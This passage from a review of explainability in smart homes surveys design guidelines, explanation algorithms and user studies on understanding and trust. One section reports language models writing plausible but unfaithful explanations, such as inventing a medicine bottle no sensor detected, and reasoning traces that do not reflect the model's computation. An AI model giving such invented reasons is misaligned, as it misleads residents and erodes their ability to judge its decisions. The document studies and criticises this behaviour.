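The paper's review covers work by Dey and by Mennicken and colleagues, who argue that technology must be able to explain its own behaviour. The paper also tells designers to keep in mind the general principles of Don Norman, who writes on the design of everyday objects. Two of these principles come close to requiring explanation. One is continuous feedback about the state of the system, and the other is a "conceptual model" that lets people predict the effects of their actions. However, the paper's own list leaves out the requirement that technology explain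 itself.

The omission could reflect a view that people gain confidence from helping to design a system, being able to adjust it and knowing that their data are safe. People with that confidence may want few explanations, just as few people want to know how a refrigerator works as long as it keeps food cold. The participants at the six European sites fit this view, since they demanded control and privacy, and none of the sixteen guidelines based on their answers calls for explanations either.

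But this covers only the people who were there when the rules were set. It leaves out the next tenant and anyone who buys a mass-produced system that other households helped to test. It doesn't cover unusual days either. The feverish occupant might have chosen the ten-minute rule herself in the spring and forgotten it by the autumn. She would have all the controls she needed, but she wouldn't know whether to change the rule, replace a bulb or call an electrician.

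The guideline on treating the world as the interface makes the lack of a guideline on explanations a bigger problem. When walking across a room counts as a command, people may not know they have given one, as they would if they had pressed a switch. A home designed this way would need more explaining than one with switches on the wall. The omission therefore looks more like an oversight than a considered position.

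### How much to reveal

*A Principle-Based Transparency Framework for Intelligent Environments* (Amiribesheli, Hosseini and Bouchachia, 2016) proposes principles for transparency. Amiribesheli and colleagues argue that residents are often willing to give a system personal information because they know that it improves their lives, but become distrustful when they don't know who sees the information, what those people see, and how and why they get it. The researchers therefore take transparency to mean an open flow of information among everyone concerned.

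One of four models adapted from software engineering divides information about a system into three layers. The shallowest is data, such as what the system collects, when, and who can look at it. The next is process, meaning how the system gathers and analyses the data. The deepest is policy, which includes why the system collects the data at all and why it doesn't use a less intrusive method.

In another model, information passes through seven steps, from being available to being something that residents can act on, and communication can fail at any of them. Suppose a resident has learned that a sensor works only at certain hours, and then sees it blinking at another time. He may conclude that somebody lied to him, because nobody explained that the blinking only means the sensor is on standby.

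The framework has six principles:

1. Gather information on how the system builds trust in its components, in those who provide information, and in the medium they use.
2. Gather information on data, process and policy.
3. Present all this so that people can find, understand, accept and act on it.
4. Make sure that the information is sound, dependable, useful and usable.
5. Provide remedies when transparency fails, and name who is responsible.
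6. Collect and disclose only what is necessary, and only to those who need it.

These principles mostly concern data and the people who receive it. Under them, the woman on the sofa would learn that motion detectors record her, who can read the records and why. She might still not learn why the lamps went out, because the framework isn't meant to explain the software's decisions about lamps.

Amiribesheli and colleagues also allow an exception that they call positive secrecy. In their example, a caregiver suspects that a resident is developing diabetes and has sensors installed in the kitchen to monitor his eating, but nobody tells him why, to spare him anxiety. This exception withholds the deepest layer of information from the person it concerns, and it is hard to reconcile with the informed consent that the authors invoke elsewhere. It also weakens trust more broadly, because a resident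 who knows that caregivers may hide their reasons can no longer trust even a harmless explanation.

Showing users more information doesn't guarantee that they will understand a system. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) reports a usability study of a conversational adviser that helps people choose products. The adviser showed exact values from its internal workings, but these alone didn't make people understand it. A heating app that displayed "occupancy 0.12" would probably have the same problem, whereas "no movement since three o'clock" would let the occupant see what went wrong. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* likewise recommends carefully designed transparency over disclosing as much as possible.

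The smart-home practitioners Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed similarly combine a few permanent cues with explanations on demand, because full disclosure can overwhelm people and silence can feel deceptive. One practitioner thought a system needn't explain everything if people always know when it is active.

That is sound advice for a microphone, where the main question is whether it is listening, but it works less well for a system that acts on its own conclusions. A small light on the wall could have shown the feverish occupant that the flat's software was active, but not that it had classed her as absent. Explanations on demand also depend on her noticing something to ask about. Designers therefore have to choose whether to explain before, during or after an action, and whether the system or the person should start the explanation.

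Vishwarupe and colleagues condense the practitioners' habits into a "playbook" with five phases. The first, "calibrate", means fitting a product to its users' culture and ethics rather than matching trust to capability. "Conserve" means protecting the product's original restraint. One practitioner recalled an assistant that came to feel pushy over successive releases, although nothing had technically broken. "Challenge" means extending autonomy gradually and letting people refuse, and "communicate" means making the product's behaviour easy to understand. "Correct" means fixing the fault, admitting that the company crossed a line and changing the behaviour. Apart from the remedies that Amiribesheli and colleagues propose for failures of transparency, the older guidelines contain little advice on what to do after a system has offended somebody.

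### When the heating goes off

The differences between the three main sets of guidelines are easiest to see in an example. Suppose that in January the software in a flat turns down the heating because the occupant has lain still on the sofa for ten minutes. A radiator, unlike a lamp, gives no sign when it turns off. She notices an hour later because she is cold, and by then nothing in the room points to the cause.

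For Bellotti and Edwards, whether a system should ask before acting depends on how much doubt there is. Ten minutes without movement leaves plenty of doubt about whether anyone is home, so the system should ask before turning down the heating. But if the flat is empty, nobody can answer. If the software treats silence as consent, it turns down the heating while an occupant sleeps, and if it treats silence as refusal, the radiators run all day with nobody home. It could also interrupt a three-hour film as many as eighteen times. The better choice within their scheme is to let the system act and make the action easy to notice and correct. A panel beside the sofa could show that the heating went down at ten past three because nothing had moved since three, with a button to turn it up again.

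The guidelines from Röcker and colleagues set an order of priority, though they don't require a panel or a reason. Comfort is in the top level and saving energy is two levels below it, so a designer who can't tell whether the flat is empty should leave the heating on. The other two sets of guidelines don't cover which mistake to risk. Röcker and colleagues also want the system to be aware of the local situation at all times, but that doesn't help here because the software's misjudgement of the situation caused the problem.

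A designer following Corno and colleagues would start much earlier, by asking occupants how they spend their afternoons and then trying the system in real homes. A few weeks of trials would probably turn up people who nap, read or fall ill. The designer would also let occupants choose how much the system does alone. These steps would improve the next version of the software, but they wouldn't tell this occupant why she is cold this afternoon.

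The advice differs again if the designer proposes a camera to detect whether anyone is on the sofa. The participants at the European sites didn't want a system to monitor them, which counts heavily against the camera. Corno and colleagues would have the designer consider privacy from the start and let the occupant set her own preferences. Bellotti and Edwards would want the occupant to know that the camera is there, what happens to the pictures and who can see them, and to control all of this.

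Much of this advice can be combined. A designer could keep the heating on for an hour by default, show the reason when it goes down, and test both features in occupied homes. A designer who has to choose should probably begin with the default, because explanations and buttons don't help someone who is asleep, and a person with a fever may not want to get up and read a panel.

### What supports the guidelines

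None of these papers compares a home that follows its guidelines with one that doesn't to see how well people's trust matches what each home can do. Bellotti and Edwards support their argument with anecdotes. Amiribesheli and colleagues apply models from another branch of software engineering and don't test the result with residents.

Röcker and colleagues consulted 55 potential users, all of them upper middle class with a higher education, by showing them pictures of a home that nobody had lived in. The researchers couldn't use the ranking data from one site, which left rankings from 45 people. They report high agreement among participants, but the overall Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was only 0.252. The agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but participants still disagreed a good deal about what an intelligent home is for.

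Corno and colleagues often support their guidelines with evidence about something other than confidence. For the guideline on social aspects, they cite a trial in which newsletters with social messages helped households save 9 per cent of their electricity. They describe it as widely demonstrated that involving users early increases confidence, but cite only one paper, on assisted living. Some guidelines are also too vague to test, such as the advice to balance autonomy with users' needs, which doesn't specify the right balance. The rule that systems should ask when doubt is significant is easier to test, since researchers could compare a home that asks users with one that acts without asking.

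User control has the strongest support. Bellotti and Edwards argued for it, the European participants wanted it when they imagined their own homes, and practitioners at Amazon, Google and Microsoft came to it through customer complaints. Their agreement is meaningful because they had different reasons and more than two decades separate the first from the last. It shows that people want control, but not whether having it makes their trust more accurate.

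Better evidence would have to come from studies with users, which were rare among the 395 papers from three journals that Corno reviewed in 2018. His search for words such as "user", "people" and "elderly" found 247 papers (62.5 per cent) that mentioned users. He then checked each of these and found that only 70, or 17.7 per cent of the total, had involved people in design or testing or had run some kind of user study. He didn't count reusing somebody else's recordings of people as involving users.

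The share varied widely between the three journals: 44 of 144 papers in the *Journal of Ambient Intelligence and Smart Environments*, 23 of 205 in the *Journal of Ambient Intelligence and Humanized Computing*, and 3 of 46 in the *Journal of Reliable Intelligent Environments*, which had published the twelve guidelines three years earlier. Corno excluded some papers whose authors proposed a system they thought people would appreciate, without asking anyone.

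## How an environment can explain its own behaviour

Bellotti and Edwards called for intelligible environments but left open how software could explain an environment's behaviour. Several research groups have since built programs that generate such explanations. Most of them trace an action back through the rules or model that produced it, so the quality of an explanation depends heavily on how the system makes its decisions.

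### Seven questions

People can ask several things about the same event. The feverish occupant whose lamps went out could ask seven:

- What did the system do? It turned off the living-room lamps at ten past three.
- What inputs did it use? It used the two motion detectors and the clock.
- Why did it do that? No detector had picked up any movement for ten minutes.
- Why did it not leave the lamps on? That would have taken some movement after three o'clock.
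- What will happen if I sit up? The detectors will pick up the movement and the lamps will come back on.
- How can I keep them on? Move at least once every ten minutes, or change the rule.
- How certain is the system that the flat is empty? The ten-minute rule has no figure for this, but a learned model might put it at 95 per cent.

People usually ask "why" when something unexpected happens, and "why not" when something they expected doesn't happen. They ask "what if" to learn what result certain inputs would produce, and "how to" to learn which inputs would produce a certain result.

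### Four answers from a decision tree

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami gave procedures for answering four of these questions when the system uses a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of tests in which each result determines the next test, until the software reaches a decision. A developer can write the tree by hand, or software can learn it from data.

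Suppose a heating controller works as follows. If the flat is occupied, it heats when the room is under 20 degrees. If the flat is unoccupied, it heats only when someone is due within 30 minutes and the room is under 18 degrees. This tree has five paths:

| Is anyone home? | Is anyone due within 30 minutes? | Room temperature | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Under 20 °C | On |
| Yes | Not tested | 20 °C or more | Off |
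| No | No | Not tested | Off |
| No | Yes | Under 18 °C | On |
| No | Yes | 18 °C or more | Off |

Now nobody is home, the next arrival is 60 minutes away and the room is at 19 degrees. The heating is off.

To answer "why", the software lists the tests it ran and their results. For example, the heating is off because nobody is home and nobody is due within 30 minutes. The answer leaves out the temperature because the software reached its decision without testing it.

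To answer "why is the heating not on?", the software collects all the paths that end with the heating on, counts how many conditions the current situation fails on each, and returns the path with the fewest failures. The path for an occupied flat fails on one condition, because nobody is home, although the room is at 19 degrees and so meets the condition of being under 20. The path for warming an empty flat before an arrival fails on two, because the arrival is too far off and the room is too warm. The explanation is therefore that the heating is off because nobody is home.

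Answering a "how to" question requires searching the whole tree for paths that end in the wanted output, whatever the current readings are. The heating comes on if somebody is home and the room is under 20 degrees, or if somebody is due within 30 minutes and the room is under 18. At 19 degrees only the first path can apply, so the heating won't start until somebody is home, however soon they are due.

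To answer a "what if" question, the software runs made-up readings through the tree and reports the result without sending anything to the boiler. If the arrival were 20 minutes away, the heating would still be off. It would come on if somebody were home at 19 degrees, or if the room were at 17 degrees with an arrival 20 minutes away. It would stay off at 17 degrees if the arrival were still an hour away.

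All four answers are correct, but the answer to "why" could easily mislead. Someone who reads that the heating is off because nobody is due within 30 minutes is likely to open the app, change her arrival to 20 minutes from now, and expect a warm flat. The heating would stay off, but for a different reason. She would have to ask "what if" or "how to" to find this out.

Even in a tree this small, the answer to "why" also depends on the order of the tests. If the developer had put the temperature test before the arrival test, the controller would make the same decision in every situation, but the answer would be that nobody is home and the room isn't under 18 degrees. If an arrival were 20 minutes off, each of the two heating paths would fail on a single condition, so counting differences wouldn't favour either "because nobody is home" or "because the room is too warm", and both would be true.

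### The Intelligibility Toolkit

Lim and Dey's Intelligibility Toolkit (2010) gave developers of context-aware applications a ready-made set of such procedures, so that they would not have to write them again for every product. It produces eight types of explanation, the seven above and a list of the application's possible outputs. It covers four kinds of decision model: rules, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and hidden Markov models, which estimate a sequence of activities from a sequence of sensor readings.

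A naive Bayes classifier can explain an estimate by showing how much each piece of evidence changed the odds, although it has no decision path to return. Suppose it has to estimate whether a flat is empty at three on a weekday afternoon. In past records the flat was empty at that hour nine times for every time it was occupied, so the odds start at 9 to 1. Ten minutes without movement are five times as likely in an empty flat, which raises the odds to 45 to 1. The front door opened and closed a quarter of an hour ago, which is four times as likely if somebody has come home, so the odds fall to about 11 to 1. This gives a 92 per cent probability that the flat is empty.

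An explanation can list these contributions in order of size, for example that the flat is usually empty at this hour, that nothing has moved, and that the door counts slightly against the flat being empty. The feverish occupant could then see that the system had registered her coming home, but that her usual weekday pattern outweighed it. The method treats each piece of evidence as independent, so two detectors covering the same hallway would count one absence twice. The explanation would report the model's reasoning accurately, but the model would be wrong.

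### Questions with an undo button

*PervasiveCrystal*, by Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues, combines explanations with controls because people who understand a mistake still need to be able to correct it. In their example, a museum visitor waves at a screen to start a film and the lights go out. He opens a menu on his handheld guide, which lists recent events as questions, newest first, and picks "Why did the lights go out?" The answer is that a film started, and that the film started because a camera sensed motion. Beside the answer are a button that turns the lights back on and another that opens a panel for adjusting each lamp.

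To make this possible, developers write every rule as an event, a condition and an action, and can add an inverse action that restores the earlier state. They also label each action with the events it might trigger. When the visitor asks about the lights, the software looks for a recent action whose label includes the lights going out. It finds the rule behind that action and reports what triggered the rule. If another rule caused that trigger, the software repeats the search until it reaches a sensor reading or something a person did.

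"Why not" questions are harder to answer because an event that never happened leaves no trace. The software has to check each rule that could have produced the event and find which of its conditions were not met. When the visitor waves again later and nothing happens, the software reports that it sensed no motion. He looks around and sees that the camera's cable is unplugged. The software had a record of the missing signal but not of the cable, and it would have given the same answer if he had been standing too still. A person on the spot can often tell these causes apart once she knows which signal to look for.

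Five volunteers, four of whom could program, tried an early version of the menu in a museum room. All five found the causes of three events, and three corrected the behaviour without hints. The menu soon filled up when a motion sensor fired repeatedly. The volunteers also couldn't predict what buttons labelled only "undo" and "do" would do, so the researchers relabelled each button with its action, such as "Stop video". The trial tested whether people could use the menu, and five people are enough to find faults of that kind.

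### Rules that somebody else wrote

Many people automate their homes with rules of the form "if this, then that", often on a free platform such as Home Assistant. These rules can surprise people who didn't write them. *SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example. Bob has set a rule that mutes the office kitchen's television while there is a meeting nearby. Alice tries to play music at lunch, and the television goes silent every time she unmutes it. An undo button wouldn't help her for long, because the rule's conditions still hold.

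SmartEx is a program that runs alongside Home Assistant. When somebody asks about an action, it collects the rules that include this action and searches the recent log for one whose conditions all held at the time and whose other actions all happened too. It infers from this timing that the rule was the cause. If a colleague had pressed the mute button just as a meeting began, SmartEx could still attribute the muting to a rule.

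The program then chooses how much to tell. The fullest explanation contains the rule, its author and the events that set it off. Shorter ones give only the events, give only the rule, or state only that somebody's rule was responsible. Bob wrote the rule, so he learns only that there's a meeting in room 1 and the television is playing. Alice gets the full version. Dana, a visitor, learns only that one of Bob's rules fired, because Bob may not want guests to know about his colleagues' meetings.

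The software chooses a version of the explanation by considering, in order, whether the person is busy, how often she has asked about the same thing, how technical she is, and whether she is the rule's owner, a co-worker or a guest. Each factor rules out some versions, but the software ignores a factor that would rule out all those left. It then picks the fullest remaining version. Taken literally, this procedure wouldn't give Dana the short version, because she is asking for the first time, and that rules it out before the software considers that she is a guest. The published table simplifies the prototype's rules, so the prototype may well handle her correctly. But a designer who wants to protect privacy should have the software check the person's role first.

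Someone who asks why the air conditioning came on may want to know why it didn't stay off or why the fan didn't come on instead, and the helpful answer differs. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) describes software that predicts which rule the person expected. It scores every rule on how similar its conditions are to those of the rule that fired, whether the person wrote it, how often it fires, and how often the system has explained it to them.

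Similarity is the number of conditions two rules share divided by the number of distinct conditions across the two. If the fan needs a room over 25 degrees with someone in it, and the air conditioning needs the same two conditions plus a summer month, the similarity is 2/3. To combine the factors, the software measures each rule's distance *b* from an imaginary rule with the best score on every factor and its distance *w* from one with the worst. It guesses the rule with the highest *w*/(*w* + *b*). The software then uses a fixed sentence pattern to state that one thing happened instead of the other, and why. If the guess is wrong, the explanation is correct but doesn't answer the user's question. Herbold and colleagues tested this in four scenarios in their own lab, which doesn't show how often the guess matches what real people had in mind.

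Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, extend SmartEx with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the environment to behave differently. They look for the smallest change, discard whatever the user can't control, such as the weather, and exclude explanations that need more than three changes. They rank the rest by the number of changes, how recent and unusual the conditions are, and how many other things in the building would also change. In a small comparison, people liked these explanations best when they wanted to fix something and weren't in a hurry.

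In one worked example, a woman finds the living-room lamp on when she wants the room dark. One rule turns it on after five o'clock and another after sunset. Two more would turn it off, one when it is sunny and one when the room is empty. She can't change the time or the weather, so the explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty.

That is poor advice for someone who wants to sit in the dark, and by the example's own rules it's also false. When several rules apply, the one with the highest priority wins. The empty-room rule has priority 3, while the two rules that turn the lamp on have priorities 2 and 4. Whether lower or higher numbers take precedence, one of those two outranks the empty-room rule, so the lamp would have stayed on after she left. This may only be a slip in the example, but the sentence is clear and plausible, and a resident would have had no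 reason to doubt it until she tried it.

### Explaining what will happen next

The explanations described so far come after the event. *FORTNIoT*, by Coppers, Vanacken and Luyten, predicts what a home will do and shows residents why. The program starts from the current state of every device and a list of expected events, such as sunset, a bus arrival or an entry in the family calendar. It takes the earliest event, finds the rules that it would trigger, checks their conditions and records the results without operating the real devices. It adds those results to the list, because they may trigger further rules, and repeats the process until it reaches a set end time. It also updates gradual changes, such as room temperature, at regular intervals. A timeline shows the predicted actions, and people can click on each one to see its causes.

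This catches chains that people tend to miss when they read rules one at a time. In one test home, one rule raises the target temperature to 21 degrees when the first person arrives, and another turns on the floor heating whenever the target is above the measured temperature. An arrival can therefore turn on the floor heating, although no rule mentions both.

A more worrying case involves the rule "if somebody is home, unlock the front door". When the father leaves in the morning, his change of location makes the software check the rule, and the door unlocks behind him because the mother is still home. In an online study, 2 of 21 people who had only the rules and expected events noticed this, compared with 20 of 21 who also had the predictions. But only 11 of the 21 with predictions could explain it. The display highlighted the state that met the condition (the mother being home) but not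 the event that prompted the check (the father leaving). Coppers and colleagues recommend showing both.

The predictions assume that the rules and expected events cover everything that matters, but these leave out someone switching on a lamp by hand and behaviour that a manufacturer has built into a device. A timeline for the feverish occupant's flat would have shown it empty at three that afternoon, along with the correct rule for the lamps. The program updates its predictions when circumstances change, but only after a sensor has registered the change.

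A follow-up, *FortClash*, looks for conflicts among the predicted actions so that residents can settle them beforehand. Gallo, Maenza and colleagues (2025) wrote that Home Assistant, Alexa routines and IFTTT, a service for linking apps and devices, did not help users find and fix such problems between rules. They have also built ExplainTAP, which connects to Home Assistant, simulates a household's rules, explains conflicts and unexpected activations, and checks the rules against the household's long-term goals.

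### Where readable paths run out

The heating tree has five paths of two or three tests each. A tree with 1,000 paths needs about ten tests per path if it is evenly balanced, and learned trees often aren't. Few people will read a sentence with ten conditions, and cutting it to the first three leaves out causes. "How to" explanations are a bigger problem, because the software might find several hundred ways to turn the heating on. Trapp and colleagues' limit of three changes keeps explanations short, but if the easiest fix needs four changes, the system can't suggest any. Vermeulen and colleagues warn that the number of possibilities to check for a "why not" question rises exponentially as an environment becomes more complex.

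Interacting devices add another problem. SmartEx assumes that no two rules duplicate or contradict each other, so each action has exactly one cause. Suppose one rule turns off the heating when a window is open and another when the flat is empty, and both conditions hold. SmartEx would give only one rule as the cause. If it gave the window rule, a resident who shut the window would find the heating still off, and might conclude that the explanation was wrong or the window sensor broken, when the other rule was still keeping the heating off.

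Most learned models have no readable path from input to decision. A random forest takes a vote among several hundred decision trees, and each tree that votes for "off" gets there by its own path. A neural network has only its numerical settings. *Towards Achieving Human-Centered Explainability in Smart Home*, a 2024 paper, notes that most methods for explaining such models were created to help developers debug and improve them, not to inform the people who live with them.

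Methods for explaining a model's decisions usually return a list of the inputs that mattered most. Some treat the model as a closed box and work out which sensor events go with which outputs. DeXAR, a system for recognising everyday activities from sensors, turns a short stretch of sensor readings into an image, with a row for each condition such as "the stove is on". Its neural network marks how much each part of the image contributed, and the software reports the rows above a threshold in a fixed sentence. A resident learns which readings counted, but not how the network combined them. A lower threshold would give more reasons for the same decision.

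### Explanations written by language models

Fixed sentences are stiff, and developers have to extend them for every new device. Language models can write fluently about almost anything, so researchers have begun using them to write explanations. But these explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not give the actual reasons for a decision. An explanation can be faithful even when the decision was wrong, as "Nothing moved for ten minutes" is in the case of the woman on the sofa.

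*Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, GPT-4o received the sensor readings and returned both the activity and an explanation. In the second, DeXAR recognised the activity and GPT-4o only put into words the readings most important to DeXAR's decision. The 247 people who rated the explanations preferred both kinds to DeXAR's own sentences and rated the second kind highest.

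The survey included only correct predictions, though, and explanations are more of a problem when the prediction is wrong. In one case someone was watching television and DeXAR predicted "taking medicines". DeXAR's own explanation was that the person had made repeated hand gestures and had been in the dining room. Most readers would see that this is weak evidence. The language model's explanation also included the claim that the person was probably handling something like a medicine bottle or a pill, in a room where people often take their medication, although no sensor had detected a bottle. In another case someone was cooking, and the language model's explanation of the same wrong prediction cited the television being on as a sign of a relaxed setting where people might take medicines.

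The researchers had instructed the model not to add inferences that the data didn't directly support, but one sample in their paper suggests that such an instruction guarantees little. The input lists only a lit stove and a person in the kitchen, while the explanation printed with it also mentions about six seconds of hand movements. The paper may have paired the wrong input and output, since another input in it does include hand movements. A resident reading only the explanation couldn't tell whether the model had invented the movements or the explanation belonged to a different input.

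High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study outside the home, found that placing text written by a language model beside charts of an AI's decisions raised people's trust and their feeling that they understood. A well-written but invented reason could have the same effect.

Fiori and colleagues suggest that a language model may give better explanations of decisions it made itself, because it has all the data. Many current models also write out a "reasoning trace", a long working text, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) argues against treating this trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. It cites evidence that traces need not reflect the model's actual computation, and that a trace can lead to a correct answer without making sense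 to a reader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also appear to show users a summary instead of the trace itself, which adds another step between the reader and the computation. In the paper's experiment with exam questions, traces and after-the-fact justifications made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments both for and against an answer did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

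When someone asks a home assistant built on a language model why it turned down the heating, the model writes a new explanation instead of looking up a recorded one. Part of that explanation is easy to check. If the assistant answers that nobody was home, the log will show whether the sensors had reported an empty flat. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a set of tests for smart-home assistants, makes a similar check when an assistant can't carry out a request. It compares the reason the assistant gives, however worded, with the labelled true reason, for instance that no such device exists, that nothing in the room can change the temperature, or that the device is already at its limit. But an assistant can pass by giving the right reason even if something else led it to refuse.

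Herbold and colleagues use a language model cautiously. Their software works out the reason from the rules and puts it in a fixed pattern, and the model only tidies the grammar, with instructions not to change the meaning. This works as long as there are rules to read. Where a language model makes the decision, developers can still use the "what if" procedure, running the same request again with one reading changed, without acting on it, to see whether the decision changes. If the assistant attributes the cold radiators to an empty flat, but they would stay cold with someone at home, the explanation is doubtful.

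Such a test needs several runs, because a language model may answer differently each time. The test can also reject a faithful explanation. In the heating tree, for example, the arrival time was on the path the software took, but changing it from 60 minutes to 20 would still have left the heating off.

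## Experiments on explanations, understanding and trust

An occupant may misread or forget a correct explanation of why the software acted, or find it reassuring without learning anything from it. Researchers have tested three claims about explanations: that they help people understand a system, that they make people trust it more, and that they improve calibration, bringing trust closer to the level the system warrants. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

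### Two experiments from 2009

Lim, Dey and Avrahami also tested their procedures' answers to "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to" questions in two online experiments, with 53 participants and then 158. Participants had to work out how an abstract system turned three inputs into an output. Each studied 24 examples, with one kind of explanation or with none. The explanations then stopped, and participants took tests of how well they understood the system and rated how much they trusted it.

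The second experiment gave these averages:

| Explanation | Accuracy on the test | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 80.0% | 3.26 |
| Why not | 74.2% | 3.0 |
| None | 61.7% | 2.46 |

What-if and how-to explanations gave little benefit. Only the why group differed reliably in trust from the group without explanations, so the why-not group's higher rating may be due to chance. The gain in understanding is more convincing. Participants no longer had the explanations during the test, so the why group's 18-point advantage must come from something they had learned.

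People learned less from "why not" explanations than from "why" explanations, probably because a "why not" explanation takes an extra step to turn into a rule, even when the two are logically equivalent. Suppose a heater is always either on or off, and it is on when somebody is home and the room is under 20 degrees. To explain why it is on, the software reports that somebody is home and the room is under 20 degrees. To explain why it is not off, the software reports that it would be off if the flat were empty or the room were at 20 degrees or more, and that neither is the case. Someone who gets only the second answer has to reverse both conditions and change "or" to "and" to get the rule for "on", and has to do so again for the next example. Some people will skip that step or get it wrong.

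A "why not" question also assumes that the user expected a different output, but participants looking at an abstract system had no reason to expect one output more than another. The why-not explanations therefore answered a question that participants hadn't asked. Such explanations could well do better in a home, where people do have expectations.

The other two types may have performed poorly for a similar reason. A what-if answer gives people only one more example when they already have 24, and people who get a how-to answer still have to connect it to the case at hand.

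The design leaves out most of what makes trust in a home difficult. Participants didn't depend on the system, so they lost nothing by trusting it too much, and none of them had been left without light by one of its mistakes. The session took about half an hour, so the ratings are first impressions. Most importantly, the system was abstract, so it couldn't be wrong about a real situation, as the flat's software was about the woman on the sofa. This means there is no correct level of trust to compare the ratings with, and no way to tell whether 3.26 was more appropriate than 2.46. The experiments therefore support the claims about understanding and trust, but can't test the claim about calibration.

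The ranking of question types didn't always hold either. Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *Why these Explanations?* that in later studies people reasoned in ways Lim and Dey hadn't anticipated, and preferred different explanations even for the same task. To find out how a phone app would behave in a new situation, some people used the what-if explanation, while others acted out the situation and then read the "why" explanation.

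### Understanding and the feeling of it

Later experiments have measured how well people understand a system separately from how well they think they understand it. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports an experiment in which 127 volunteers predicted the decisions of a simple AI system. Some had received causal explanations (this happened because of that), some counterfactual ones (this would not have happened if that had been different), and some only descriptions of the decisions. The counterfactual group predicted more accurately than the group given only descriptions, but no more accurately than the causal group.

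Participants nevertheless liked the counterfactual explanations much better. Summed satisfaction ratings averaged 27.83 for counterfactual explanations and 22.79 for causal ones, and participants also trusted the counterfactual explanations more. They trusted causal explanations less than the descriptions, which explained nothing. In the 2009 experiment, "why" explanations, the closest equivalent to causal ones, had produced the most trust. People in the later experiment understood the system equally well with causal and counterfactual explanations but trusted it differently, so their trust must have depended on something other than what they had learned, perhaps on how the explanations sounded.

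Some people don't understand the explanations they receive. *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025) tested an explanation of the phone apps that record which other phones have been nearby to warn people about an infection. Like an intelligent environment, such an app senses people without being asked and draws conclusions about them. Of the 46 participants who received the explanation, only 29 answered more than half of the comprehension questions correctly, and 25 said that they understood the app better afterwards. Receiving the explanation had no significant effect on trust, and people who understood it were no more willing to trust the app than people who didn't.

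Many studies measure only whether people feel they understand a system. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, the language model's text raised perceived understanding for all seven kinds of chart it accompanied. It also reliably raised perceived trust for all except a chart about job prediction, and trust grew more among people who already used AI often. Without a test like the one from 2009, the study cannot show whether the text helped people predict the system's next decision.

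### Trust in homes that explain themselves

*Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021) tested how explanations affected people's confidence in a smart home that tracked the activities of a fictional resident called Pat. Participants read one of four kinds of explanation, or none, and then rated how strongly they agreed that they were confident in the home's ability to track Pat accurately. Without an explanation, their ratings spread over the whole scale. Confidence was reliably higher with two of the four kinds, SHAP and Anchors. SHAP assigns each sensor reading a share of the result, while Anchors names a few conditions that are enough to settle the result almost regardless of the other readings.

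The gain was small. The published test statistics imply that the kind of explanation accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. With some 5,400 ratings, even a difference of that size is statistically significant. The participants also saw only activities that the home had identified correctly, though they didn't know this. Their extra confidence was therefore justified, but only because the researchers had left out the mistakes. The same explanations might have raised confidence in a wrong identification just as much. The survey by Fiori and colleagues has the same gap.

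*The Effect of Explanation Design on User Perception of Smart Home Lighting* examines Philips Hue, a home lighting system. The researchers interviewed ten people and then showed 452 others three everyday lighting scenarios online, with different kinds of explanation. Participants viewed explanations positively, but receiving one could reduce their sense of control over the lights. They also preferred explanations based on the system to explanations based on the user. "The evening schedule has started" would be a system-based explanation, and "you usually dim the lights at nine" a user-based one.

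The loss of control makes some sense. Someone who sees the lights dim may not think about it, but a message giving the reason reminds her that the system decided without her. A message about her habits also reminds her that it has been tracking them. If she cannot change the outcome, explanations may only draw attention to her lack of control.

*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) supports this reading. It compares four versions of a coaching robot, which differed in how openly they informed people, whether they gave people control, and whether they took the initiative. Of the two versions that took no initiative, the one that gave people control but disclosed little had a higher average trust rating (4.46) than the one that disclosed a lot but gave no control (4.10). The version that combined openness, user control and initiative had the highest rating, 4.81.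 The experiment doesn't show how much each feature contributed to that rating, because it tested only four of the eight possible combinations.

Trapp and colleagues compared their counterfactual explanations with causal ones in a more realistic setting. They showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six puzzling scenes in a home and an office. After each scene, the participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. They usually ranked having no explanation last. On average, they rated the language of the causal explanations as much clearer (4.24 against 2.94), but the content of the counterfactual ones as slightly more useful (3.65 against 3.53).

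One scene, in which a speaker stayed silent although somebody expected music, shows why. According to the causal explanation, the speaker remained off "because no rule was executed", which is clear and true but unhelpful. According to the counterfactual explanation, it would have been on if there had been no meeting. This takes longer to work out, but only this explanation links the silence to the meeting. Trapp and colleagues didn't measure trust. They also reminded participants before each scene that all the explanations were correct, so the comparison shows which explanations people like, but not whether they would have noticed a false one.

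### How much to explain

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) is the best-known evidence that a lot of transparency can be worse than some. In an online course where students graded each other's work, an algorithm adjusted the grades because some students mark more harshly than others. Kizilcec randomly gave 103 students one of three levels of information. Some saw only their final grade, some also read an explanation of how the algorithm worked out grades and why, and the rest got both, plus the original marks from their fellow students and the details of the adjustment.

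Students who received a lower grade than they had expected trusted the system less, unless they had the explanation given at the middle level of information. The additional figures brought their trust down again. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference to trust.

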